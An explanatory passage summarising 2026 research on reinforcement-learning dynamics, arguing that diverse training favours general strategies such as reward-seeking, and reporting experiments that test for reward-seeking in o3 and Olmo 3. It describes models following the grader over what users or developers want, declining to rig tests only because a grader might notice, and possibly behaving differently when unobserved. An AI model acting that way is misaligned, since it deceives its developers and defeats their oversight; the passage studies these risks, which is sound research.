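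The formula shows that training on more kinds of task helps a rare general strategy catch up with common local ones. Suppose 100 kinds of task share the training equally, and the model uses a particular trick in 10% of its attempts at one of them, which is 0.1% of all attempts. A strategy that works on every task gains weight just as fast if the model uses it in only 0.1% of all attempts, provided it has the same advantage. With ten kinds of task and the same total number of attempts, the model would need to use the general strategy in 1% of them.

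One such strategy is to work out what the grader will reward and do that. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with computing power held fixed, favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. A separate toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to the same hypothesis. In it, reward-seeking can start out rarer than other strategies and still overtake them if the training is diverse enough. The boundary between the cases where it does and does not overtake them is roughly a straight line on a logarithmic plot, as the arithmetic above would suggest.

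A model can seek reward without cheating. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could rig its program to pass the tests but refrains because a grader would probably notice. Such a model would give the developers the output and accuracy they wanted, and it might stay accurate on new kinds of task. But it could behave differently if it concluded that no one was checking. Training on varied tasks teaches a model not to depend on whatever changes between them, but a grader is present in every task, so the variety would not teach the model not to depend on the grader.

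A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulates 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each, where reward depends only on an action's hidden quality. The trait is more common among good actions, just as water is more common in photos of ducks. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right.

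Højmark and colleagues looked for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's language model o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions were more likely to follow the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and did not find the effect. Both results may be right, since the two models were trained differently. Testing the prediction would require varying the diversity of the tasks while holding computing power fixed, which neither experiment did.
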